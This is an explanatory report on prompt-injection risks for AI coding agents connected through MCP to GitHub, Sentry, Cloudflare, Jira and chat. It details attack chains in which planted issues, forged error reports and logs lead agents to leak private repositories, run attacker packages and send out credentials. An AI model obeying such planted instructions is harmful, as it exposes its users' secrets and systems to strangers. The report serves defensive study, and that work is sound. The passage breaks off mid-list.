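# AI coding agents connected to email, chat, issue trackers and cloud accounts: the security risks

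## What are coding agents connected to, and how do the connections work?

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading and editing code, running commands and calling other programs until it finishes a developer's task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Many developers now also give these agents access to the systems around the code: the issue tracker where users report bugs, the error monitor that collects crash reports from the running product, team chat, email, the cloud accounts where the product runs, and the build pipeline (often called CI), which automatically tests, builds and releases code when a repository changes.

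Developers connect agents to these systems because the information needed to fix a bug is spread across several of them, and the fix has to pass through others. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how work proceeds when a model has no tools. The model suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the document, creates the ticket and runs the pipeline by hand, while the model guesses at whatever it cannot see. Connections also create security risks, because they can expose the agent to text written by strangers, give it access to private data, or let it change something outside the developer's machine. Many connections do more than one of these.

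### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program around it, here called the application, turns that text into action by repeating four steps:

1. The application sends the model a body of text: the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the work so far.
2. The model writes a reply, which is either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool, with the tool's name and the inputs to give it.
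3. The application checks the request against whatever rules or approval prompts it has, and runs the tool.
4. The application adds the tool's output to the body of text and returns to the first step.

A long task can take hundreds of rounds. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in tool-using AI systems, stresses that the model never connects to a data source directly, because the application stands between them. Every action therefore passes through software that could refuse it. The model also works only from the text the application supplies, and after a few rounds most of that text may come from tools and very little from the user.

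### Why text can take control

The model receives all of this text as one sequence, including the developer's request, a stranger's bug report and the output of a test run. Model makers label the segments to distinguish a tool's output from a user's message, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. But the labels are also part of the model's input. They make the model less likely to follow an instruction in a bug report as if it came from the developer, but they don't rule it out.

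Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants text in material that the model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The name echoes SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separate channel for data. In many of the systems that Gaire and colleagues surveyed, instructions and data share one context without strong isolation. They list documents, emails and tool outputs as carriers of planted text, and call the attack *indirect* prompt injection because the text comes from a third party rather than the user. The indirect form is the main worry for coding agents, because the user is usually the victim.

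A hijacked agent carries out an attacker's instructions with its user's permissions. The attacker needs only a way to place text where the agent will read it, not a password or a conventional vulnerability. Planted text often fails, and how often depends heavily on the model and the wording. An agent can also go wrong with no attacker present. Gaire and colleagues give the example of a model that hallucinates which inputs a tool takes, so sensitive data ends up in a public log. A hijacked agent and a mistaken one can look much alike to the service that receives the call, and limits on what the agent can do help with both.

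### Five ways to extend an agent's reach

An integration is any connection that lets an agent read from or act on a system outside the code it is working on. Five kinds are common, and one agent can have all five at once.

An **MCP server** is a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling those tools. The MCP documentation's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, connecting to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service. An agent in the editor can then look up crash reports while it works on the code that crashed.

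**Command-line programs with a stored login.** A coding agent that can run commands can run any program the developer has installed. These programs may include `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, and the similar tools that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply for their clouds. The developer logs in once, and the tool keeps a credential (a token, key or logged-in session) that proves to the service that a request is authorised. When the agent runs `gh` to open a pull request (a proposed change to the code), GitHub attributes it to the developer. This kind of access is the easiest to overlook, because nobody had to set up a connection for the agent and none will appear in its list of integrations.

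Makers of AI products also offer ready-made connections, called connectors, that a user switches on from a menu. Anthropic's Claude has a directory of them. Many are MCP servers, so they differ from the first kind mainly in who chooses and configures the connection, which can be someone other than the user. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once for a whole organisation, so that each employee has it from first login. An employee's agent may therefore have access to company systems that the employee never decided to connect.

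Some agents start work from a chat message or ticket. Since 2025 GitHub has let users assign an issue to Copilot, which then works on the problem on GitHub's machines and proposes a change. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, takes tasks from messages in the chat service Slack. In these products the ticket or message is the task, whereas an agent running on a developer's computer would only consult it while working. Users need rights in the repository to assign an issue, but on a public project anyone with an account can usually write the issue.

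In a build pipeline, an event such as a new pull request starts the agent, often with nobody watching. Claude Code, for instance, runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. Agents can use their integrations there too. *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, a trade-press report from Diario TI, notes that GitHub Actions was among the first places where Anthropic enabled two newer MCP features for Claude Code, in October 2026.

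Some of these kinds of connection are easier for a security team to see than others. An organisation can list its approved connectors and pipeline jobs, but stored logins on laptops are much harder to count, and an inventory of MCP servers will miss them.

### MCP step by step: "read ticket 42"

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders*, a retrospective by two of its lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). MCP reduces the number of connectors that developers have to write. Connecting ten AI applications to fifty services would otherwise need 500 separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations.

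An MCP connection has three parts. The application, which the documentation calls the "host", runs the agent loop. It contains a separate MCP client for each MCP server it uses, and each client maintains the connection to its server. The server fetches information or makes changes.

Suppose a developer has connected an agent to a ticket tracker and types "read ticket 42 and fix the bug". Before the model can use the tracker, the client has requested a list of the server's tools with a `tools/list` message. The server replies with an entry for each tool. One might have the name `get_ticket`, a description such as "Return the title, body and comments of a ticket", and a schema that requires a ticket number. The application merges the tools of all connected servers into one list for the model. The descriptions are therefore part of the model's input before it reads any tickets. Whoever wrote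 the server chose their wording, and a malicious author can abuse this.

The model then chooses which tools to call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that governs these exchanges, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context. The sequence of requests therefore depends on the text the model reads, rather than being fixed in advance by a programmer as in conventional software, and some of that text may be hostile.

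The model's choice is still only text. The application turns it into a call, and the client sends the call to the server. Without the fields for protocol version and client identity, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_ticket",
    "arguments": { "number": 42 }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the ticket and returns a result with the same `id`:

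```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Ticket 42, from a guest user: the login page stays blank after I reset my password."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The application adds this result to the model's input and the loop repeats, perhaps with a search of the code for the password-reset function.

The inner `text` field is important for security because it puts a guest user's words in the same stream as the developer's request. The message would be just as valid if the guest had added a sentence asking whoever fixes the bug to post the project's configuration file in a comment. The `isError` field records only whether the call failed. Model Context Protocol allows optional annotations for the content's intended audience, priority and last modification time, but the model can't rely on them to determine who wrote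 a passage or whether it is allowed to act on that passage.

Besides tools, servers can offer "resources", such as files or database records for the model to read, and "prompts", which are reusable templates for instructions. In November 2026 Anthropic began letting servers provide "skills" as well, in public beta, according to its *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). Skills are written guidance on how to do particular kinds of work with the service, and Claude loads them when a task calls for them. Diario TI observes that this gives a server's provider influence over how Claude uses the service, and that the announcement does not explain how the guidance is reviewed.

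### Local and remote servers

A local MCP server is a program on the user's machine. The application starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. A remote server, such as Sentry's, runs elsewhere, typically on the systems of the company whose service it exposes, and the client reaches it over the web. A local server usually has one client, while a remote one serves many customers at a time.

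*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports that the protocol was originally designed only for local use, with one desktop application communicating with one process on the same machine. The July 2026 revision completed a long move away from that design. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it, so companies can run servers like ordinary web services.

Local and remote servers carry different risks. Installing a local server means running someone else's code, normally with the same access to files and stored logins as the developer has. A remote server's code stays on the provider's machines, but the provider receives whatever the agent sends and can change the server's behaviour without anyone installing an update. "Local" refers only to where the program runs, so a local server for a ticket tracker still sends its requests to the tracker over the internet. Gaire and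 colleagues relay a warning that people who use "MCP server" loosely for both arrangements misjudge what each can access.

In July 2026 Anthropic was previewing "tunnels", which connect Claude to MCP servers inside a company's private network without opening those servers to the public internet. Tunnels keep strangers from contacting the server, but they don't stop it from returning a ticket that contains a stranger's text.

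### What the protocol leaves to its implementers

MCP standardises messages. According to its architecture documentation, the protocol does not cover how an application uses its model or manages the text it has gathered. Most of security also falls outside the protocol. The November edition of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) sets out principles of user consent, data privacy and tool safety, but says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

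Two products can both conform to MCP even if one asks the developer before every tool call and the other never asks. The 2025 edition states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the document treats such words as formal requirements only when they are in capital letters, and this "must" is in lower case. The current page on tools says, with the capitals, that there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call. In standards language, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason.

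The current rules require servers to validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and "sanitize" tool outputs. Sanitizing is easy when the problem is stray control characters or malformed data, but it is far from clear what it would mean for a bug report in plain English, where a planted instruction can look just like a helpful suggestion.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026, lists further tasks that fall to implementers, including tying a session to an identity, distinguishing permission to read from permission to delete, and keeping logs from which an investigator could reconstruct what happened. The NSA found that many implementations had no authentication, and that many kept minimal logs or none. It also found that a server the user had already approved could often gain new capabilities without being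 approved again. The guidance predates the July revision, which tightened the rules on authorisation, so its remarks on authorisation may be out of date. Approval and logging still depend largely on the product, so MCP support alone is little evidence that a product is safe.

### How widely developers use MCP

The most common measure of adoption is downloads of the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Their count covers the SDKs for Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby.

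Other counts from 2026 do not match exactly. In late July Anthropic reported over 400 million a month, while the protocol's release announcement of the same day (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gave close to half a billion across the four SDKs with the highest level of support. A slide by Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (Jones, in *MCP is Growing Up*) gives 68 million for November 2025, well below the maintainers' later figure for that month. All of the series still rise steeply.

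Download counts don't measure the number of users. A build pipeline may fetch the same library on every run, hundreds of times a day for one small team, and a library also counts as downloaded when it arrives as a component of another package. The number of available servers is a little more concrete. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed over 950 in July 2026. By late November the company claimed more than 10,000 connectors for Claude, a figure that Diario TI notes has not been independently verified. The November figure may well count more than directory entries, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of tenfold growth in four months.

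Claude handled over 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP integrations in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on a talk Soria Parra gave that September. This is a closer measure of actual use, but it covers one company's products and does not separate coding from office work, and a single task can involve dozens of calls.

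## How does a new connection change what a hijacked agent can do?

The effect of a new connection depends heavily on what the agent can already reach. A security team might approve a connection to an error monitor because it only reads crash reports, and later approve one to team chat because it only posts messages. An agent with both connections can read text that a stranger put in a crash report and post a message in response. If the agent can also read customer records, the stranger may be able to get them.

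### What theft and destruction require

An attacker needs three things to steal data through an agent. The first is a source, an integration that can bring an outsider's text to the agent. The second is data worth stealing that the agent can access. The third is a sink, an integration the agent can use to send data out or change something. For theft, the sink has to put the data where the attacker can read it.

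The best-known name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta", comes from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison, the programmer who also coined the term "prompt injection", warns that there are almost limitless ways to send stolen data out. Any tool that can make a web request will do, because the agent can put the stolen text in the requested address, and the attacker can read it in the receiving server's logs. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click is enough.

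Willison lists more than a dozen AI products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, mostly by blocking the route the stolen data took out of the product. That works when one company controls every tool in the product. But when a developer connects four companies' services to one agent through MCP, none of those companies controls the whole combination.

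Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, describes the danger as a sequence of tool uses, which it calls a "toxic flow". Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* stresses that no single step needs to be malicious, since each tool may be working as designed. Both companies have a commercial interest because they offer software that looks for such flows, but the analysis agrees with Willison's. The agent has to send the private data last, but it can read that data before it reads the attacker's text. For example, an agent that has been working in a customer database already holds the data the attacker wants when it opens a hostile ticket.

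An agent needs fewer capabilities to destroy data than to steal it, because nothing has to be sent back to the attacker. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the documentation for its scanner, defines a "destructive toxic flow" that requires only a source of untrusted content and the ability to change something. An agent that reads public bug reports and can delete a database meets both conditions, even if it can't send data to outsiders. An agent can also delete the database by mistake, without reading any untrusted content.

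An agent that can change things can also give an attacker whatever ingredient of theft was missing. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent connected to a chat service and to the files on its user's computer. An attacker posts an instruction in a shared channel. The agent reads the channel's history and adds a line to a file that the computer runs whenever the user opens a terminal. From then on, the attacker's program runs on that machine and can read and send data without further help from the model. Checking for the three ingredients of theft is therefore not enough when an agent can write files that another program will execute.

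### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

All three ingredients can come from a single integration. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers used a test account with one public repository, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private repositories containing personal projects and information about the owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, an Anthropic application, through the MCP server.
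2. Acting as the attacker, they opened an issue on the public repository, which any GitHub user can do. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reproduces its text. It praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and requested a new chapter about the author in the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. The chapter was to draw on all of the author's repositories and list the other projects the author was working on. The text added that the author did not care about privacy.
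3. Acting as the owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository.
4. Claude, running the model Claude 4 Opus, read the issues, followed the planted request and fetched material from the private repositories.
5. Claude wrote the new chapter and submitted it as a pull request to the public repository. Anyone could now read the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

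heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, a German press report, notes that the private information never reached the README itself. That made no difference, since a proposed change to a public repository is as visible as the repository.

Neither Invariant Labs nor heise found a bug in the server's code. The server listed issues, read files and opened a pull request, using an account that was allowed to do all three. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server. heise blamed both careless users and MCP, whose authentication specifications at the time it considered poor. But better authentication would not have prevented this attack, because the server had already correctly identified the account it was using.

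The user gave the agent access to both private and public repositories by connecting the account, and gave it a reason to read a stranger's text by asking it to look at the issues. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions. A user who kept the prompts on would have had several chances to stop the attack, the best of them at the pull request. But each prompt covers only one call, and the application never asks whether information from the private repositories may go into the public one.

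The demonstration was a single successful attack, using one model from May 2025 and accounts that the researchers controlled. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. A credential limited to the public repository would have blocked it whatever the model did.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the operating system allowed it to write files in the directory where it was installed. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which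 was in the same directory. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to state which of them it was acting for. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Similarly, asking an agent to go through public bug reports is fairly safe while it can reach only the public repository. The same request becomes dangerous once someone widens the agent's access, even though nobody has changed the model, the application or the server.

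An agent is harder to reason about than a compiler. Planted text can influence it, and its authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may also decide differently from one run to the next.

In the paper's example of such a chain, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. It can check who is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

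Researchers differ in how they use "confused deputy". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where the agent is allowed to access something its user is not, as when an employee asks a company agent for everyone's salaries and gets them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any agent that planted text has redirected to serve an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

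The difference affects which fixes work. In the salary case, the company can fix the problem by having the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. That would not have helped in the GitHub demonstration, where the agent was already acting with the owner's permissions and the owner was entitled to read every file. The wider meaning fits most attacks on a developer's own agent, while the narrower one matters when a team shares an agent, for instance in a chat channel whose members have different permissions.

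The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also favours comparing prompt injection to a confused deputy problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and may never be fully repairable. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection could, at worst, do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For a new connection, that means considering what a hostile stranger could do with it and everything the agent already has.

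### Counting the paths

The possibilities for a hijacked agent multiply quickly as it gains connections. Suppose a company connects one agent to GitHub, Sentry, Slack and AWS (Amazon's cloud platform), and later adds email. The table shows the part each service can play.

| Service | Source | Private data | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Issues on a public repository | Private repositories | Public pull requests and comments |
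| Sentry | Error reports containing outsiders' text | Not counted | Not counted |
| Slack | Messages from outside members | Internal channels | Messages that outside members can read |
| AWS | Not counted | Databases and stored files | Files in publicly readable storage |
| Email (added later) | Messages from anyone | The mailbox | Messages to any address |

The first four services provide three sources, three stores of private data and three sinks. An attacker can combine any source with any store and any sink, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths. One path runs from a Sentry error report to an AWS database and out through a Slack message. Another uses GitHub as the source, store and sink, as in the demonstration. Email can also serve as all three, so adding it as a fifth service more than doubles the number of paths, to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

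The count rests on the assumptions that one agent can use all the services in the same task, with permission to read and write where the table requires it, and that nothing in the application stops information from passing between services. The other assumptions are that the company has removed personal data from its Sentry reports, that the agent cannot write to Sentry, and that AWS holds no text from outsiders. The AWS assumption is generous, since the logs of a public website often contain text that visitors typed. Each service counts once per column, however many tools it offers.

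The number of paths a new connection adds depends on which parts it can play. A second error monitor that served only as a source would have raised the original 27 paths to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. A destructive path needs only a source and a sink. If the agent can do damage through each of the three sinks, there are 3 × 3 = 9 destructive paths, and adding email raises the number to 4 × 4 = 16.

An agent with 64 possible paths is not 64 times as likely to lose data as an agent with one, because the paths share a model, an application and often the same approval settings, and some are much harder to use than others. An attacker needs only one path that works, so going from no complete path to one can matter more than going from 27 to 64. For example, an agent that can read Sentry reports and an AWS database but can't send anything out has no path for data theft until someone lets it post to a public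 repository.

Many coding agents have a source and a sink before anyone adds an integration, because a shell (the ability to run commands) and open web access let them read a stranger's web page and send data to any address. With this extra source and sink, the company in the example starts with 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 paths, not including the files and stored logins on the developer's machine. For such an agent, even a read-only connection to a private store completes a path.

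Invariant Labs goes further, arguing that a proper analysis has to consider every possible combination of tools. With ten tools, there are 1,024 combinations. To make the task manageable, its software graphs the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, then scores the sequences that would end in a leak.

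### How many MCP tools can play each part?

Zhao and colleagues, whose paper first circulated as *Mind Your Server*, tried to measure how common these capabilities are. They collected about 12,700 MCP servers from three public directories and kept the 2,191 they could install and run with a standard command. They connected to 1,360 of these, which offered 12,230 tools in total.

The team then used three language models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, to assess from each tool's description and inputs whether it could fetch text from outside (a source), read private data, or send data out (a sink). A tool counted only if all three models agreed. For a 2026 revision of the paper, the team also ran tools to confirm what they could do, and the totals fell sharply.

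| Part the tool can play | Flagged from descriptions | Confirmed by running |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 2,652 | 487 |
| Private data | 2,121 | 406 |
| Sink | 1,144 | 190 |
| All three | 16 | 2 |
| At least one | 5,666 (46%) | 1,062 (8.7%) |

The share of servers with at least one such tool also fell, from 78.5% to 27.2%. The lower figures are better evidence of how many tools an attacker could use. The often-repeated claim that nearly half of all MCP tools are exploitable is based only on tool descriptions. But the lower figures may miss some tools, because about 30% of the servers need a token, and confirming what a tool does with private data requires an account that holds some.

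Requiring three models to agree filters out one model's odd classifications, but it can't correct for a misleading tool description, because all three classify from the same text. The results for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work, look doubtful. The models flagged 30 of its server's 46 tools as sources, 15 as sinks and none as giving access to private data, although companies routinely keep private code there. Across the whole census, they assigned more than one of these roles to only 235 tools. The true number is probably higher, because a tool that reads tickets can easily return a stranger's text and a customer's private details in the same result.

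All 16 tools flagged for all three parts run commands. A command can download a web page, read a local file or send that file elsewhere, so one such tool is enough for the whole theft. Among servers for communication and email, 63% had a tool flagged for private data and 78% had one flagged as a sink, the highest shares of any category. Sources were most common among servers for searching and retrieving information, at 89%.

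The team also built ten complete chains from the tools, and nine worked when the application ran tools without asking for approval. Zhao and colleagues cite figures suggesting that this setting is common, with about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approving everything automatically.

The sample covers about a tenth of the servers the team collected, and it over-represents those that are easy to install on a developer's own machine. It leaves out servers that companies run only as remote services, and it gives a server with a handful of users the same weight as one with thousands. The team also did not observe which servers people connect to the same agent, and that choice determines whether one agent has a source, a private store and a sink.

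## How can tickets, error reports, chat messages and emails take control of an agent?

Text from an outsider reaches a developer's agent in two stages. First, the outsider gets the text into a system the agent can read, such as an error monitor or a ticket tracker. Later, a developer asks the agent for help with new items in that system, and the agent fetches the outsider's text along with the rest. The attacker doesn't need to know when that will happen or who will ask.

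A channel's exposure depends largely on who can put text into it. Some systems accept text from anyone on the internet, some from anyone who can send an email, and others only from people the company has invited. Developers can easily misjudge which group a system belongs to, because they use it behind a company login and rarely see how text gets there.

### A forged error report

The most widely reported attack of this kind goes through the error monitor Sentry. Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, introduced it under the name "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026).

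The attack begins with a key that Sentry's customers publish on purpose. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends an error report to Sentry using a DSN (Data Source Name), a string that contains an address and the key. The page's code runs on the visitor's computer, so any visitor can read the DSN. Sentry documents this as safe because the key lets its holder send reports but not read them. That was reasonable while only people read the reports, since a forged one could do little more than waste an engineer's time. But a coding agent can act on what it reads, which makes the key much more useful to an attacker.

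The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website and sends Sentry an invented error. Sentry processes it exactly as it would a real crash, according to *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review. An error report has several free-text fields, including the error message and the names of extra details that a program can attach. Tenet filled these with Markdown, a notation in which a few punctuation marks turn a line into a heading or a block of code.

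The disguise takes effect when Sentry's MCP server returns the report to an agent. The server formats the report as a single document with its own headings, and the attacker's headings look the same as the server's. Under one of them, "Resolution", the attacker's text recommended running a diagnostic command. Tenet Security describes the result as visually and structurally indistinguishable from Sentry's own guidance on fixing errors. An ordinary comment planted in a ticket is shown as a user's comment, but this text appears to come from Sentry, so a model that has learned to be wary of strangers' comments has no sign that a stranger wrote it.

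A developer then makes a routine request, such as "fix unresolved Sentry issues", the example in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. That request helps the attacker because it covers every open report, including those no person has looked at. If the developer asked only about a crash they had seen, the agent would be much less likely to fetch the forged report.

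The agent follows the advice and runs the command. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the command in Tenet Security's test used `npx`, which downloads and runs a package from npm, the public library of JavaScript software. Tenet's package only confirmed that it had run. A hostile package would run with the developer's permissions and could collect whatever the developer's account can read. Tenet lists Amazon cloud keys, GitHub tokens, git credentials and the addresses of private repositories. Hyrax adds credentials for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their software on servers.

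Once the package starts, the attacker no longer needs the model, and the agent's approval prompts don't apply to what the package does. The private data and a way to send it out were already on the developer's machine, so the connection to Sentry supplied only the untrusted text.

Tenet also gave the agents detailed standing instructions to ignore untrusted data, but they still ran the command. An agent can follow such instructions only if it recognises the data as untrusted, and the forged section looks like Sentry's own text.

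Tenet also claims that conventional security products miss the attack because they look for unauthorised behaviour and, as Hackread quotes it, "this attack contains none". Each step does use access that the developer has granted to the agent. But the claim goes too far if it means that only a new kind of product can help. Blocking the machine from downloading unfamiliar packages or connecting to unfamiliar addresses would interrupt the attack without having to understand what the agent was doing. Tenet, which sells runtime protection, concludes that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. Hyrax, which sells code review, concludes that the lasting check is reviewing proposed code changes. That would be too late here, because the command runs on the developer's machine before there is a change to review.

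### What Tenet's figures count

This research is widely quoted for its figures of 2,388 exposed organisations, more than 100 hijacked agents and an 85% success rate, which often appear in one sentence but measure different things. All three come from Tenet, which launched commercially on 17 June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), eight days after the date on its post.

For each of the 2,388 organisations, the researchers found a valid DSN that would accept forged reports. According to Hyrax, they searched public code, an index of internet-connected systems called Censys, and the small scripts that load Sentry on websites. Since DSNs are public by design, the count mainly measures how many Sentry customers the search found. It does not measure how many of them have connected an agent to Sentry, and without an agent a forged report only clutters a list. Only 71 of the organisations, or 3%, appear in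 Tranco's ranking of the million most popular websites.

The accounts describe the figure of more than 100 differently. Tenet Security says it saw over 100 agents act on injected errors "in controlled testing". Hackread says AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, while Infosecurity Magazine refers to over 100 real-world targets. These counts may not be the same, because one company can run many agents. The accounts agree that the tests reached real organisations, one of them linked to a technology company worth about $250 billion. Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026), a blog post from another software company, says the organisations had consented, but the summary in Tenet's own post does not mention this.

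The 85% is the share of test attacks in which the agent ran the planted command, not a share of the 2,388 organisations, most of which Tenet never reported testing. Published accounts disagree about which agents the rate covers. Infosecurity Magazine gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor (an AI code editor) and OpenAI's Codex, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes it similarly. Callahan's *Agentjacking* (2026) gives it as the rate against Claude Code alone. None of the three gives the number of attempts, the model versions or the approval settings.

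Pinggy says that most of the failed attempts were cases in which the agent stopped to ask for confirmation. If so, the 85% success rate partly reflects how often the agents could run commands without asking, and it would change with the approval settings even if the model stayed the same. The rate is fair evidence that the attack often worked on the agents of mid-2026 in Tenet's set-up, but it is not an estimate of the chance that the attack would work on a particular company's agent. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

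### Sentry's reply

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Tenet says, and the press reports repeat, that Sentry's leadership acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did switch on a filter that blocks one specific string of text from Tenet's test. Vaughan (2026) adds in *Agentjacking* that Sentry left the underlying problem to the makers of models and agents. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry suggested putting a defence in middleware, which is software that sits between the tool and the agent.

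Sentry has a good case about incoming reports. Its service has to accept whatever text a crashing program produces, from any browser, with a key that cannot be secret. No filter can reliably separate a real error message from an invented one, and an attacker can reword a message that a filter has blocked. Rewording may take little human effort. In a later laboratory test that SecurityWeek describes, Tenet used one AI session to attack another, and each refusal by the target revealed wording that it would accept.

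The case is weaker for what Sentry sends out. Its MCP server controls how a report appears to an agent, so it could mark every field that came from the report or strip the formatting that makes a field look like a heading. A planted instruction could then no longer pass as Sentry's own advice, although some models would still follow it.

Tenet released a free set of configurations called Agent-JackStop. Callahan says they tell the agent to treat content from MCP tools as untrusted and require a person's approval before it runs a command that came from an external tool. The instruction about untrusted content resembles those that failed in Tenet's own tests, so most of the benefit probably comes from the approval requirement. Forkast notes that the configurations cover only Cursor and Claude Code. It also reports that the problem has no CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track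 a known flaw, because there is no single product to patch. Scanning for CVEs will therefore not detect the problem.

### Other monitoring services, and an AI in the middle

TechSpective (2026) names two other companies that, like Sentry, accept reports from the public: Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, and Datadog, which monitors software and servers. Even without a key, a visitor can plant text in a website's logs, because they record what visitors send, such as the address they request and the name their browser gives itself, and either can contain a sentence.

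Tenet tested these routes in a follow-up published in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, attacks using text planted in Cloudflare logs succeeded against Claude Code in nine of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 50% to nearly 100%. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Code ran the attackers' code and sent out cloud credentials and other secrets from its environment.

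The harm from the Cloudflare route also depends on what the agent's connection permits besides reading logs. Cloudflare keeps the logs and also controls where a customer's web traffic and email go. Tenet described agents rerouting both, which opens a path around the company's firewall. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an attacker who receives a company's mail may be able to take over accounts that the agent never had access to. An agent that can only read the logs cannot reroute traffic or email, whatever text it finds in them.

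Another of the August attacks put a second AI system between the attacker and the coding agent. Sentry offers an AI agent called Seer, which analyses errors and suggests fixes. In Tenet's test, Seer read a forged report and repeated the fake fix as its own suggestion. The coding agent followed that suggestion and ran the attacker's code. Labelling fields is much less useful against this kind of attack. Even if Sentry marked the entire original report as untrusted, the coding agent would receive new text written by Sentry's own AI. Every summary and rewrite would have to preserve the warning about where the advice came from.

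### Tickets that start as a customer's email

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* showed that a malicious ticket in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, could make Cursor leak secrets from a repository or from the developer's own files. This risk exists even though people normally need an account to create a ticket, which makes an issue tracker look safer than an error monitor. Marina Simakov of Zenity published the finding on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs (2025).

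The attacker doesn't need a Jira account. As Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, explains, companies often link Jira to Zendesk, a service for handling customer support, so that an email to the support address automatically becomes a ticket. The attack then takes this path:

1. The attacker emails the company's support address with what looks like a technical problem.
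2. Zendesk records the message, and the link between the two services copies it into Jira.
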